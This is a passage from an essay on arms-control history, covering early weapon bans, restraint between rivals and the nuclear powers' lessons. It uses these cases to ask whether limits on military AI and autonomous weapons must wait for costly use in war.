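The observers noticed the machine guns, and European armies bought more of them after 1905, along with more heavy artillery. In Nye's terms this was simple learning, because the armies did not ask whether infantry attacks would still work. Japan's victory made that question easy to avoid. If an army wins a war with the help of AI, its admirers may similarly struggle to separate what the software contributed from what the army achieved in spite of it.

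### Bans that came first

Blinding lasers are the best evidence that states can agree to restraint before a weapon's use has done serious harm. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, when most governments considered such weapons science fiction. Attitudes changed in early 1995, when two kinds of laser for use against people came on the market. Human Rights Watch lobbied hard in Washington, and the Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled its research programme. In October governments added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor writing in Lawfare, calls this by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. By her account, no signatory has broken it and no state has used a permanently blinding laser in war.

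Explosive bullets are an older example. The Russian army developed one in 1863 to blow up ammunition stores, and by 1867 it had a version that would also explode inside a human body. Russia offered to renounce the bullets if others did, and in 1868 nineteen states signed a declaration banning small explosive projectiles before their use had spread. Armies have since violated the declaration's wording with tracer rounds and small grenades, but they haven't generally used bullets meant to explode inside people. However, Britain insisted that the ban apply only to wars among the signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies.

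These campaigns did draw on evidence from earlier wars, which partly supports the pessimist's view. In 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a pamphlet titled *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, and the comparison with soldiers blinded by gas helped to win governments over. But if the harm done by one weapon can persuade governments to restrain a different one seventy years later, restraint on a new weapon need not wait until it is used. Anyone campaigning about military AI can already point to land mines, or to the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

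Armies have also abandoned mistaken ideas about new weapons without fighting a war. In the 1950s the US Army replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" divisions of five battle groups each, spread out to survive on an atomic battlefield. Plummer (2025) recounts in *The Case for Caution* that the Army found the groups too small for prolonged combat and their command posts too fragmented to direct them. It gave up the design after nearly a decade, without using it in the kind of war it was meant for. The case is only modest evidence about arms races, because the Army was changing its organisation rather than restraining its use of a weapon, and no rival stood to gain from the change. But it does count against the premise that armies change their views only through operational use.

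Expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and make a larger wound, are a problem for the premise that restraint depends on what states lose and gain by using a weapon. Police forces prefer them because they stop people more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Britain had already used them in colonial wars when other governments proposed a ban in 1899. Its delegate defended them in openly racist terms, saying that "savages" kept advancing after ordinary bullets had hit them. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban because using the bullets was damaging its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted them.

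The premise that restraint needs costly use first is false if only military costs count, and that is the version that would worry a negotiator. Counting reputation as a cost can save the premise. But if conscience, habit and the long-standing dislike of poison also count, the premise means little more than that governments do what they think best on the whole.

### Restraint between rivals

In 1523 Henry VIII restricted gun ownership to people with an income of at least £100 a year. Twenty years later, when England went to war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or older to have guns. The rulers of Japan kept guns scarce for about 250 years. They gave up little by doing so, because they had no strong neighbours and faced few rebellions. That changed in 1853, when American warships arrived and found coastal guns more than two centuries old.

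Fear of a rival can lead a country to use a weapon even when that fear is mistaken. Germany feared French gas weapons, but these were some grenades that hadn't worked and an artillery shell that American newspapers had reported but that didn't exist.

Anti-personnel mines show how rivalry can undo restraint that governments have already accepted. According to one estimate, 110 million mines were in the ground across 68 countries by the mid-1990s, and they killed thousands of civilians a year. The harm had been known for decades. Watts dates the campaign against mines to the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the 1980 convention included rules on marking and recording minefields, but many armies ignored them. Support for a complete ban grew from only 14 states in 1995 to 122 signatories in 1997.

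The main changes over those two years were in the campaign and the forum. The evidence about mines can't have changed much in that time. The 1980 convention works by consensus, so any member could block a ban, and Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately in Ottawa. States have since destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines, though the United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty.

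Russia then used mines heavily in its invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and the first withdrawals took effect that December. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. Natalie Nunn, a lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that humanitarian gains are fragile when a weapon seems useful and armed forces have already built it into their plans. These governments still knew what mines do to civilians, but mines had become more valuable to them because they now thought a Russian invasion was more likely.

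The premise that no rival will go first has exceptions, some of them large. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their biggest warships, with Britain and the United States allowed five tons for every three of Japan's. They wanted to avoid the expense of an arms race and did not need a naval disaster to persuade them. The limits lasted 14 years, until Japan let them expire. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, partly because it judged them of little use on the battlefield. The Soviet Union signed the convention against them in 1972 while secretly building a new and much larger programme. American restraint survived this cheating, though largely because the United States didn't think it was giving up much.

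A more defensible premise is that rivals will seldom forgo a weapon they value unless each can see that the others are doing the same. Five governments could check this for battleships by counting one another's ships, but no government could count the Soviet Union's germ laboratories.

### The cases together

| Limit | Significant use in war first? | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | No | Yes, in spirit |
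| Gas shells, 1899 | No | No; Germany fired them from 1914 |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | No | No; it lapsed, and major powers rejected the renewal |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Yes |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes, in colonial wars | Largely |
| Gas, 1925 | Yes | Largely, between powers able to retaliate |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | Yes | No; it failed within weeks of war |
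| Bombing of civilians, 1939 pledges | Yes | No; it failed within a year |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Yes | Largely, with withdrawals since 2025 |
| Infantry attacks on machine guns, 1904–05 | Yes | No limit; armies repeated them in 1914 |

Excluding the last row, where nobody proposed a limit, restraint more or less held in three of the five cases that followed significant use and in two of the four that did not. The difference between 60 and 50 per cent is weak evidence, because reclassifying a single case could reverse the order and these are well-known cases rather than a random sample. But the table includes cases where restraint failed after terrible use and cases where it held without any, so costly use is neither sufficient nor, on this evidence, necessary.

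The second column also doesn't show who was harmed. British soldiers did not suffer from British expanding bullets, and the farmers who stepped on mines had no say in military plans. In both cases the harm had to become a political problem for governments before it could change their conduct. With Germany's saw-backed bayonet, the users themselves suffered. According to CNAS, Germany withdrew it in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing any German they caught with one.

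### What successful limits have in common

Watts lists six properties of a weapon that affect whether governments will accept limits on it:

- how effective it is, including whether it reaches targets that nothing else can;
- how new it is, where the record is mixed;
- how widely armed forces have deployed it;
- whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes;
- how much it disrupts the existing balance of power;
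- how notorious it is with the public.

Disruptive weapons are hard to regulate, even though powerful states often want to ban them. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, which threatened armoured nobles, but the ban had no effect.

Crootof lists eight factors, which partly overlap with his. As CNAS summarises them, bans are more likely to succeed on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and less likely on weapons with proven military value or a unique ability. A narrow, clear rule and an earlier treaty to build on both help. Public campaigns matter somewhat. It also matters how many states join and whether those states have the weapon.

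Scharre and Lamberth sort the factors into two groups. Whether states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems, which includes its tendency to destabilise a crisis. Whether the limit can work depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can follow it in war, whether states can check on each other, and how many states must agree. They found that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference. States have broken binding treaties and kept to unwritten understandings.

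None of these lists includes previous use in war as a separate factor, but use affects the other factors in ways that can help or hinder restraint. It reveals a weapon's military value and the harm it does, and may make the weapon notorious. It also gives armed forces a reason to buy more, train with it and defend its funding. Watts finds that states are somewhat more willing to limit weapons they haven't deployed, while widely deployed ones are "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof". By the time a disaster shows the harm, the weapon can therefore be hard to restrict, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

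### Do early bans hold only for useless weapons?

A defender of the pessimist's argument can reply that early bans, including the one on blinding lasers, hold only where governments have little to give up. The protocol on blinding lasers permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which do much the same job on the battlefield. Governments accepted the balloon ban of 1899 when balloons could hardly hit anything, and several lost interest once aircraft improved. Military AI promises far more than balloons did, so on this view an early ban on it would presumably lose support too.

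Much of this is true. Watts and Crootof both think effectiveness is probably the most important factor, and no early ban in the table covers a weapon that anyone has shown to be decisive. But the same is true of the later bans. Gas had already failed to win a war when it was banned in 1925. Submarines had proved effective, and the suffering they caused did not produce a lasting rule. If low military value explains why bans succeed both before and after a weapon is used, then use matters mainly because it reveals that value, and governments may have other ways to learn it.

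The reply also becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that states gave it up. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development when the ban was negotiated, so armies were at least interested in the technology, although these weapons seem to have been meant mainly for use against optical equipment rather than eyes. Expanding bullets are plainly effective, yet most armies still don't use them.

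Governments are also poor at judging a weapon's military value in advance. They underrated the submarine in 1899 and overrated the bomber after 1918. Uncertainty can make agreement easier, because no armed service has yet organised itself around the weapon. It can also make a government unwilling to give up a weapon that might win a war, and the current enthusiasm for AI probably has that effect. But high expectations can also lead states to support a ban if they expect the weapon to put them at a disadvantage. Britain refused to ratify the balloon ban of 1899 but supported its renewal in 1907, when it had begun to worry that aircraft would threaten its navy.

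So the reply works as a warning about valuable weapons. It doesn't rescue the claim that costly use must come first.

### What military AI resembles

Military AI is too broad to have a single precedent. CNAS compares a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops would break the industrialization pledge. But governments did limit some industrial products, and they might be able to limit particular uses of AI.

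A rule that no machine may order a nuclear launch has much in common with the laser ban. It is narrow and clear, few states have to agree to it, and it leaves them free to use AI for most other purposes. But no state could see whether its rivals were obeying it. Uncrewed ships that operate near a rival's fleet are easier to observe. CNAS suggests rules for how such ships should behave around others, which would closely resemble the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

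Decision-support systems that propose targets look more like the bomber. Any limit on them would probably be a matter of degree, such as how long an officer must spend on each target or how much evidence a strike requires. An enemy can't observe such limits, and commanders would be under pressure to relax them whenever the war was going badly. Even a dreadful mistake might not lead to lasting restraint, because the military responsible could blame the officer, promise better software and keep using the system.

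Drones that hunt tanks and ships are uncomfortably similar to submarines. Suppose governments agree that a person must approve each attack. The rule is easy to follow while the drone has a working radio link. Once the enemy jams the link, obeying the rule means bringing the drone home or losing it, much as obeying the law of the sea meant surfacing the submarine. Armed forces that build such drones to get past jamming would be promising not to use the ability to attack without a link, which is what they paid for.

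Autonomous weapons that attack people are the most disputed case. Nunn thinks governments should treat them as they treated blinding lasers and act before such attacks become normal, prohibiting systems that choose and attack people without meaningful human control and regulating the rest. Crootof thinks the laser ban is a poor precedent, because autonomous weapons share few traits with lasers or other weapons that states have successfully banned. She seems closer to the truth about the technology. A laser built to blind people is a distinct object with one purpose, while autonomy may be a software setting on a drone that an army already owns. CNAS points out that states could avoid this problem by banning all small armed drones, regardless of how sophisticated they are. Such a ban would be much easier to verify, but it would also require armies to give up what the war in Ukraine has shown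 to be one of their most useful weapons.

The time for acting early is also running out. In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a researcher on the regulation of new weapons, distinguished three times to regulate a weapon: before its first use in battle, while its use is new and still limited, and after long and widespread use. Ukraine has already used simple autonomous drones in battle, so it is too late to regulate that kind of drone before its first use.

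The mine may be the better guide. Like an autonomous weapon, it is cheap and attacks without a further human decision. Many armies can make it, and its victims are often civilians. Its history suggests that a broad ban is possible even after decades of use, but also that the states closest to danger may leave the ban when they feel they need the weapon. Nunn thinks autonomous weapons could be worse in one respect, because they could be harder to remove. Engineers can map and clear a minefield, though slowly and at some risk. A way of choosing targets spreads through software, manuals and supply contracts, and an army that wanted to be rid of it would have to find it in all of them.

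## What the nuclear powers learned, and when

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so governments have had to learn about them mostly from tests, calculations and near misses. Nye divided what the United States and the Soviet Union learned into five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, control over them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. He found that they had learned more in some areas than in others. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, added that the two governments often reached the same belief separately, long before they cooperated on it.

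### Destructive power

The United States changed who could order a nuclear strike within days of first using the bomb. In July 1945 American commanders received orders to drop atomic bombs on Japan as they became ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ruled that nobody was to drop a third without his express permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Later presidents also claimed the decision to use nuclear weapons as their own, although Eisenhower let some commanders use them in an emergency if they couldn't reach him.

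Truman's order settled who would decide whether to use the bomb, but it didn't rule out using it again. The hydrogen bomb did more to convince both governments that a nuclear war would ruin whoever started it. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific exploded with about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, more than twice what its designers had expected. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles away.

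Winston Churchill said the following year that the atomic bomb had left human affairs within human control but the hydrogen bomb had not. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet leader and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he couldn't sleep for several days, until he convinced himself that nobody could ever use them. He still thought his country had to be prepared. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" until 1985. Nye points out that both sides had by then behaved for decades as if they believed this.

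Soviet leaders learned how destructive nuclear weapons were without having used one in war. They learned more from observation than the European officers who watched the Russo-Japanese War and still believed in infantry attacks, perhaps because a hydrogen bomb test makes it hard to believe that brave troops could overcome the weapon.

### Control of the weapons

In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a civilian adviser that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. When the adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy. So a general acting on his own views could cause a loss of control, as could a madman or a thief.

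The United States also kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. When members of Congress toured these bases in 1960, they found armed aircraft with German pilots and a single American sentry to stop anyone taking off without permission. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These are electronic locks that keep a warhead from working until somebody enters a code. The inspection and some engineering studies prompted the order before anyone had stolen or fired a weapon, and four months before the Cuban crisis. It still came 17 years after Hiroshima and about eight years after the first American nuclear weapons arrived in Europe. The armed services were less keen on locks for the weapons they controlled themselves. American bombers didn't get them until the 1970s, and missile submarines didn't until the 1990s.

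In October 1962 the United States learned from spy plane flights that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so Khrushchev had his final reply read over the radio. During the crisis, an American aircraft on a routine flight near the Arctic strayed over Soviet territory.

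By June 1963 the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), Nye called the test ban the first arms control agreement of any significance.

The crisis frightened the leaders into acting on proposals they already had. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, largely because of fallout, and Schelling was among those who had suggested a direct line before the crisis.

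### False alarms

Near misses that did not frighten the leaders had smaller effects. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes one in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the last morning of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack was running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

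Seventeen years later, a simulated attack was again mistaken for a real one. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. The air force then built a separate centre for running tests.

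That repair dealt only with test tapes. In June 1980 the screens showed missiles again, first 2 and then 220. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same form as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Engineers changed the messages and added error checks.

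In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines, and Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. The satellite system had been on duty for only about a year. Engineers revised the software and later compared the system's reports with those of satellites in a different orbit, which viewed the same clouds from another angle. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and the public heard of it only in the 1990s, so American officers could not learn from it at the time.

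That November NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians dispute how close this came to war. Reagan was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders might really fear an American attack, and he took a more conciliatory tone in public from January 1984.

Another American review in those years came about without an accident or harm to anyone. *WarGames*, a 1983 film, is about a teenager who hacks into a nuclear command computer and nearly starts a war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study of war games about cyberattacks, credits the film with prompting Reagan to order a major review of the real computers, which led to a 1984 directive on their vulnerabilities.

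The two governments also made agreements about accidents. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of any accidental or unexplained event that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to open centres in both capitals to exchange notices such as warnings of missile tests.

### The spread to other countries

The superpowers based their policies on the spread of nuclear technology mostly on what they expected to happen. In the 1950s Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme helped other countries develop nuclear energy, partly to improve the public image of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union helped China with its nuclear programme until the two countries fell out. Both governments gradually realised that technology exported for peaceful purposes might be used to make weapons.

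China tested a bomb in October 1964. The CIA considered the country "near the margin of bare subsistence", so if China could build a bomb, many other countries could too. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought as many as seven countries besides West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons fairly soon: China, India, South Africa and Israel, which all eventually did, and Japan, Australia and Sweden.

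In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima but less than four years after China's first nuclear test, which was quick for nuclear diplomacy. The superpowers agreed more easily because the treaty mainly restricted other countries. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join, and France and China stayed out for more than two decades.

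Officials had still not fully absorbed the lesson about exports. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with the help of materials it had acquired for civilian use. Nye recounts that by then the American agencies that were supposed to control nuclear energy were promoting it, and that President Carter met fierce resistance from industry and Congress in 1977 when he tried to slow the use of plutonium as a fuel.

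### Missiles, defences and multiple warheads

The nuclear powers took longer to learn about arms-race stability. In 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would lead both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin found this absurd because he saw defensive weapons as a way to save lives. Yet five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. The two governments also signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea.

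But the Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. American engineers had developed missiles whose warheads could hit separate targets, partly to get through Soviet missile defences. The United States deployed these missiles on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The Soviet Union followed on land in 1974 and at sea in 1979.

Suppose again that it takes two warheads to destroy one missile silo. If every missile carries one warhead, a country must fire 200 missiles to destroy 100 of its rival's, so attacking leaves it worse off. With two warheads on each missile, it breaks even. With three, as on the new American land-based missile, it needs only 67 missiles to destroy 100. The largest Soviet missile carried ten, as in the earlier example. Adding warheads therefore turned a force that was fairly safe in a crisis into one that gave each side an advantage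 if it fired first. A freeze on launchers made this worse, as Schelling noticed, because it limited the number of targets while letting the number of warheads grow.

American officials began to worry about this when the Soviet Union started to catch up. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more. In February 1974 officials argued that this advantage, once strategically meaningless, could now let the Soviet Union threaten American silos. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, said later that year that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world in which missiles carried multiple warheads.

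In April 1970, two months before the first US missiles with multiple warheads were ready, the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both suspend such weapons. That was the time to do it, because a country can watch its rival's flight tests from a distance, so a ban on testing might have been enforceable. After the tests, satellites could still count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. And neither government wanted to give up the extra warheads after paying for them.

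The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed one of the main reasons for having multiple warheads, but they stayed in service. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated them on land-based missiles, but it never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002. The United States was the first country to put multiple warheads on land-based missiles. It finished reducing those missiles to one warhead each in 2014, 44 years after the first deployment, but kept several on each submarine missile. Russia still kept multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and China has since deployed them too.

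### Forces and doctrine

In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie and his colleagues argued that having more atomic bombs than the enemy would not be decisive, and that a country's safety depended on keeping some bombs that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Bombs were scarce and seemed wasted on any target smaller than a city, so they thought a few protected ones would be enough.

Hydrogen bombs upset this because they were powerful yet could be made small enough for missiles, which cut the warning of an attack to less than an hour. In the 1950s analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force, calculated that a surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground. The United States learned from this analysis, without first suffering a nuclear attack, that it needed to protect its forces. It put bombers on alert, built protected silos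 and in 1960 sent its first missile submarine on patrol.

Early American doctrine was to answer a serious attack with massive retaliation. In 1960 the bomber command produced a war plan for dropping 2,164 megatons on the Soviet Union and China, because it thought of them as one bloc. It was hard to believe that an American president would do this over a minor clash. The weapons had to be usable to deter anyone, but if they were made more usable, somebody might use them. Nye calls this the usability paradox.

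Strategists responded by making deterrence more complicated, adding plans for limited strikes, attacks on military targets and gradual escalation. Governments backed these plans by stationing troops abroad and changing alert levels. The plans required more weapons, which in turn made new plans possible. The American arsenal passed 30,000 warheads in the 1960s, and the Soviet arsenal reached about 40,000 in the 1980s.

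It is hard to say how much of this was learning. When a general questioned the expertise of Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, Enthoven replied, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Neither man had any experience against which to test the theories, and nor did anyone else. Nye thinks strategists spent enormous sums based on abstract formulas. In 1979 Kissinger predicted that American nuclear weakness would make the Soviet Union take far more risks. Nye says the opposite happened, which seems broadly right, although the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

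Soviet officers also disagreed about nuclear war. In 1965 General Talenskii wrote that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that nuclear war could still serve a political purpose. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that giving up on the possibility of victory would morally disarm soldiers. Neither government settled the matter, perhaps because both men had a point.

| Area | Main prompt | Main step | Years after 1945 |
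|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Use in 1945, then hydrogen bomb tests | Truman's order, 1945; joint declaration, 1985 | 0; 40 |
| Control | Inspections, then the Cuban crisis | Locks, 1962; hotline, 1963 | 17; 18 |
| Spread | The Chinese test and forecasts of more | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 |
| Arms-race stability | Analysis and expense | Limits on missiles and defences, 1972 | 27 |
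| Force structure | Analysis of surprise attack | Missile submarines, 1960 | 15 |

### Did they learn, or did they bargain?

All this assumes that governments made agreements because they understood the danger. The 1972 agreement is evidence against that view. If both sides had wanted stability above all, they would have first limited missiles with multiple warheads, which threatened it most.

The historian John Maurer has a better explanation, which is that the United States left out multiple warheads because it was ahead in them. He separates American officials into cooperative arms controllers, who wanted each side to remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation, and competitive ones, who wanted to limit Soviet strengths and protect American leads. Gerard Smith, who headed the American delegation, was a cooperative arms controller and argued for limits on multiple warheads. Melvin Laird,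 the defence secretary, was a competitive one, and Nixon privately doubted that mutual vulnerability was a good basis for peace.

According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 study of the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991, the United States kept competing in this way until the end of the Cold War. In 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles and 20 per cent on submarines, while the United States had 24 per cent on land and 50 per cent at sea. American officials came to define stability mainly as safety from large Soviet land-based missiles. They said much less about their own increasingly accurate weapons or Reagan's plans for missile defence. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on both. The treaty reduced both countries' arsenals, but it put the tightest limits on the Soviet weapons that most worried Washington and left American technology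 relatively unrestricted.

This is persuasive about the terms of the treaties. It is less persuasive about why the two governments wanted treaties at all, since a country that cares only about advantage can refuse to negotiate when it is ahead. The missile-defence treaty also limited a technology in which the United States was strong. (A competitive arms controller could reply that Congress was reluctant to pay for missile defences anyway. In 1969 the American system survived in the Senate by a single vote.)

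The answer also depends on what counts as learning. Jeffrey Knopf, whose article the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, distinguishes a neutral use of the word from one that implies improvement. American officials who discovered how to use the language of stability to get a better deal had learned something in the neutral sense. Knopf thinks anyone who wants to prevent nuclear war should look for learning that rivals share, and START provides weaker evidence of that kind of learning.

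Cameron thinks the superpowers instead used arms control to preserve their joint dominance of the world. The test ban of 1963 made it harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, which mattered greatly to Moscow, and in return the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept nuclear weapons from countries that might otherwise defy both superpowers. The 1972 agreements came when allies on each side had become restless and the public was tired of paying for the Cold War.

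On this view, even the new American weapons make some sense. They worried the Soviet Union, but they also reassured allies that the United States could still defend them, which gave those allies less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had gone wrong by neglecting the race in technology. Cameron answers that the kind of stability Schelling wanted had never been the only aim.

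According to Cameron, Khrushchev concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that confrontation had failed, but Kennedy's view was less clear. In November 1962 Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way because its forces were superior. He may have said this to calm a nervous ally, since he already doubted that superiority was much use. In June 1963 he praised cooperation in a speech, but McNamara then told the Senate that the test ban could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The crisis could be used to justify both a treaty and a build-up, and both followed.

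Perhaps the agreements depended on parity (roughly equal forces) rather than on insight. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it thought the plan would preserve the American monopoly. Serious talks about limiting missiles began only in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. China, with more than 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, still refuses to accept limits until the other two make large cuts. Parity probably explains the date of the 1972 agreements better than any idea about stability. It doesn't explain why the two countries reached agreement in 1963, when the United States was far ahead, or why they adopted the locks, which required no agreement with Moscow.

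Sagan argues that the absence of nuclear war may owe more to luck than to anything governments learned. During the Cuban crisis, the American fighters sent to protect a lost spy plane carried nuclear missiles because they had been rearmed for the alert. American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One of the submarine's crew later said that the captain had wanted to fire it. American officials drew their conclusions from the crisis without knowing how dangerous it had been. They did not learn about the torpedo for decades, so it can't have influenced the hotline or the test ban.

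Sagan also argues that organisations have reasons to hide their mistakes and that extra safety devices can create new ways to fail. The return of the test-tape problem in 1979 supports him. Eight decades without a nuclear war do little to undermine his argument, because they are only weak evidence that the risk was tiny. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46 per cent.

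Luck and learning are compatible, though. Luck may explain why nobody fired the torpedo, but warheads have locks because somebody noticed a danger and acted to reduce it.

### Lessons that lapsed

According to *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, mutual deterrence and arms control were deeply embedded in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union by the end of the Cold War. The missile-defence treaty seemed especially secure. Like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it had outlasted its negotiators and survived a serious temptation to abandon it, when Reagan announced a missile-defence programme in 1983.

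In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty anyway, mainly to build defences against countries such as North Korea. The treaty ended in June 2002, after 30 years, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. In 2018 President Putin announced several new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. McNamara had warned Kosygin about this kind of response in 1967, when the United States was arguing against missile defences and the Soviet Union was arguing for them.

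New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) notes that each country could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

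In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (The Moscow Times, 2026). It expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had still not replied to the offer, and that neither country now has any binding limit on its deployed long-range weapons.

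The American government had a reason for this. Thomas DiNanno, its senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power made no sense when the United States faced several (RFE/RL, 2026). That describes the problem fairly, but it is a weak argument for dropping the limits on Russia while looking for something better. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both countries now seem poised to deploy more weapons.

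Some of what they had learned outlasted the treaty. Hours after it expired, the Pentagon said the two armed forces would resume a high-level dialogue suspended in 2021. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 statement on nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no plan for talks on cutting arsenals. Xi proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

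Three presidents could therefore agree on the oldest lesson about nuclear war while no treaty limited their forces. The limits had ended because the rivals, the technology and the value each government put on being free to build had changed, not because anyone had forgotten why the limits existed. Governments can easily repeat a belief about nuclear war, but they keep a limit on missiles only while it remains worth keeping.

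### Use, near misses or analysis

The nuclear powers learned the most basic lesson quickly, from the use of the bomb in war. Even so, the hydrogen bomb tests seem to have done more than Hiroshima to convince Soviet leaders of it, and the tests revealed a destructive power that nobody had used in war.

The other lessons came from near misses or analysis, and more of them came from analysis. It led to protected forces and most of the case against missile defences, and it contributed to the locks and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also produced some very expensive nonsense, because nobody could check it against a real nuclear war. Even sound analysis was often ignored. A large majority of senators saw the problem with multiple warheads before deployment, but this didn't stop the deployment.

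Near misses produced fewer ideas than analysis did, but they were better at getting leaders to use them. Within ten months of the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a treaty, both based on proposals that were years old, because the crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev at the same time. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 frightened some officers for a few minutes and mostly led to better software and a new test centre. Analysis probably taught the governments more overall, but the Cuban crisis did more than any study to change how they treated each other.

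Neither superpower suffered a nuclear attack before accepting locks on its weapons, a hotline or limits on missiles, which is evidence against the claim that restraint must wait for a disaster. It doesn't quite refute the claim, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already been bombed, and everybody who read a RAND study or lived through the Cuban crisis had seen the photographs. Nobody can know whether the studies and the crisis would have persuaded people who hadn't seen them.

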